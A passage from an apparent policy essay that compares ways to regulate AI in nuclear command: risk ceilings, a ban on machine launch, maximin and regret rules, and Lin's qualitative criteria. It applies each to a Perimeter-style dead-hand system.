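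Saltini and Pan acknowledge that event trees handle human error, organisations and safety culture poorly, which is why reactor regulators have kept some fixed requirements and still insist on several layers of protection. They also accept that states might find that they can't estimate the risk of AI in nuclear command with any confidence, or that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate. That may be true, but a state that couldn't estimate the risk couldn't enforce the ceiling on it. Even under favourable assumptions, proving that an automatic system met the ceiling would take about 60 million simulated alarms without a failure.

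The proposal seems to have drawn little direct response. A later policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, also recommends a standard risk assessment but sets no numerical limit. Testers would measure how often an AI system makes things up, attack the system to find weaknesses, and observe operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Those observations could help estimate the share of the machine's errors that people catch, which is the number most needed for an event tree. Without a limit, officials would still have to decide how many missed errors are too many.

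### A ban on machine launch

A ban on automated launch decisions requires no estimate of probability or damage. This is an advantage when the estimates are poor, because the ban doesn't depend on a model that could wrongly show a system to be safe. The ban also still applies in a crisis, when a high estimate of the chance of attack could seem to justify almost any action.

A rule requiring human control is hard to word. Lin notes that existing promises to keep humans "in the loop" don't make clear whether the loop includes judging early-warning data or recommending targets. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, under an American defence act for 2025, the use of AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. A machine that told a president to launch might comply with this requirement, as long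 as the president gave the order and crews carried it out.

A ban can also miss dangers outside nuclear command. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites using conventional weapons. If the other side also used those satellites for its nuclear forces, it might take the attack as the start of a nuclear strike. The attack wouldn't violate the ban, because no machine would have launched a nuclear weapon. AI Frontiers argues that humans might start a nuclear war but that AI won't any time soon. If that is right, a ban would mostly forbid something that states weren't going to do.

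Lin also argues that nobody could verify an international agreement on military AI. Satellites can photograph submarines and missile silos, but not software. Inspectors would have to examine the code itself, and a state could easily disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that nuclear states shouldn't rely on such agreements for protection against one another.

This problem is less serious for a dead hand than for most military AI. A state that secretly broke the ban would make its retaliation more reliable, but the machine would deter nobody unless the state revealed it, and with it the violation. A state can also ban such a machine at home without any agreement. That would remove the risk that its own machine launches by mistake, although rivals' machines would still endanger it.

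### Avoiding the worst outcome

When probabilities are unknown, a cautious person might choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin. It works well for someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom that may be poisonous, because eating it could kill them and skipping it would only leave them hungry.

The rule usually gives no answer about launch arrangements because the worst case is the same with or without a dead hand. If a state regards failed retaliation as a loss, its worst case is an attack that goes unanswered, which can happen even with a dead hand because the machine may fail. If the state instead regards retaliation as additional slaughter, its worst case is an attack followed by retaliation, which is also possible under both arrangements.

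A related rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best alternative would have. If the machine launches on a false alarm that a leader would have rejected, the regret from having built it is D, the damage from a mistaken launch. If an attack goes unanswered that the machine would have answered, the regret from not having built it is F, the loss from failed retaliation. With D five times F, building the machine has the larger worst-case regret, so under this rule it should not be built.

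But a dead hand might also have deterred the attack. The regret from not building it would then be A + F, the attack plus the failed retaliation. In the earlier example, that is six times F, so the rule now favours building the machine. But the machine might instead provoke an attack and then fail to respond. The regret from building it would then also be A + F, and the two options are equal again. The result depends on which possibilities the analyst includes, however unlikely they are.

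The natural way to fix the rule is to choose the option that makes the worst outcome least likely. But this requires estimating the probabilities that the rule was supposed to avoid, including how a dead hand affects the attack rate.

### Screening by criteria

Lin proposes a qualitative test instead. He considers a use of AI in the nuclear forces less risky if one or more of these conditions hold:

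- mistakes have only minor consequences
- civilian companies are pursuing the same use or a similar one
- people have enough time to review the results
- there is a clear right answer to check the results against
- the rest of the system can work without the AI
- someone can detect a failure and limit the damage

Predicting which missile parts will soon wear out meets most of these conditions, but recommending a response to an attack meets few, because leaders have little time and there is no agreed right answer. The test can therefore distinguish between uses that a ban on machine launch would treat alike, and officials can apply it without estimating the probability of war.

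Lin says that no common measure can combine the six conditions, so policymakers should consider them together. The more conditions a use meets, the more likely it is to make sense. But counting the conditions gives them equal weight, though some matter more than others. A machine could meet five of them and still kill millions of people if it failed. Lin also doesn't say how many conditions a use must meet. His test is useful for deciding which projects need closer study, but two officials could apply it honestly to the same project and disagree about whether to build it.

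### One dead hand under five rules

The expected-cost rule and its four alternatives can lead to different conclusions about the same machine. Suppose a state proposes a dead hand with Perimeter's reported design, in which sensors look for nuclear explosions but officers in a bunker decide whether to fire. The probabilities in Delegation Risk Framework imply that such a system would cause one mistaken launch in 400,000 years.

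| Rule | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost, on the published figures | Build it | Attacks, or the loss from failed retaliation, smaller by a factor of 3.7 |
| At most one mistaken launch in 10 million years | Reject it | False detections 25 times rarer |
| No machine launch | Allow it | Removing the officers |
| Least bad worst case | No answer | Nothing, while both options can end in nuclear war |
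| Lin's criteria | Probably reject it | Missiles that someone could disable in flight |

Applying Lin's criteria to the dead hand takes some judgement. It does well on two conditions, because other instruments can confirm a nuclear explosion and the normal chain of command can work without the machine. It clearly fails on the consequences of a mistake and the means of limiting them, since there is no publicly known way to disable missiles in service after launch. Whether it meets the other two conditions is doubtful. Scientific networks also detect nuclear explosions, but they don't pass on launch authority. The leadership reportedly has between 15 minutes and an hour to stop Perimeter, but that doesn't help if the leaders are alive and only the communications have failed.

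Saltini and Pan's broader goal of not increasing the risk could give a different answer from their numerical limit. Perimeter was reportedly meant to let leaders wait during an ambiguous warning. The corrected calculation gives 0.0007 mistaken launches a year by leaders and 0.0000025 by the dead hand. If the dead hand made leaders just 0.4 per cent less likely to launch on a false alarm, it would prevent more mistaken launches than it caused. It would then meet the broader goal, although the system as a whole would still be about 7,000 times over the limit.

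Changing the design can reverse two of the verdicts. Suppose engineers remove the officers, so that the machine fires the missiles itself, and improve the sensors until it makes only one mistaken launch in 20 million years. The machine's own rate now meets the ceiling, but the ban forbids the machine. A state could follow the reactor regulators and combine a numerical limit with a fixed requirement, here that people must carry out the launch. It would then reject both versions and lose any deterrence they would have provided, a loss that neither rule covers.
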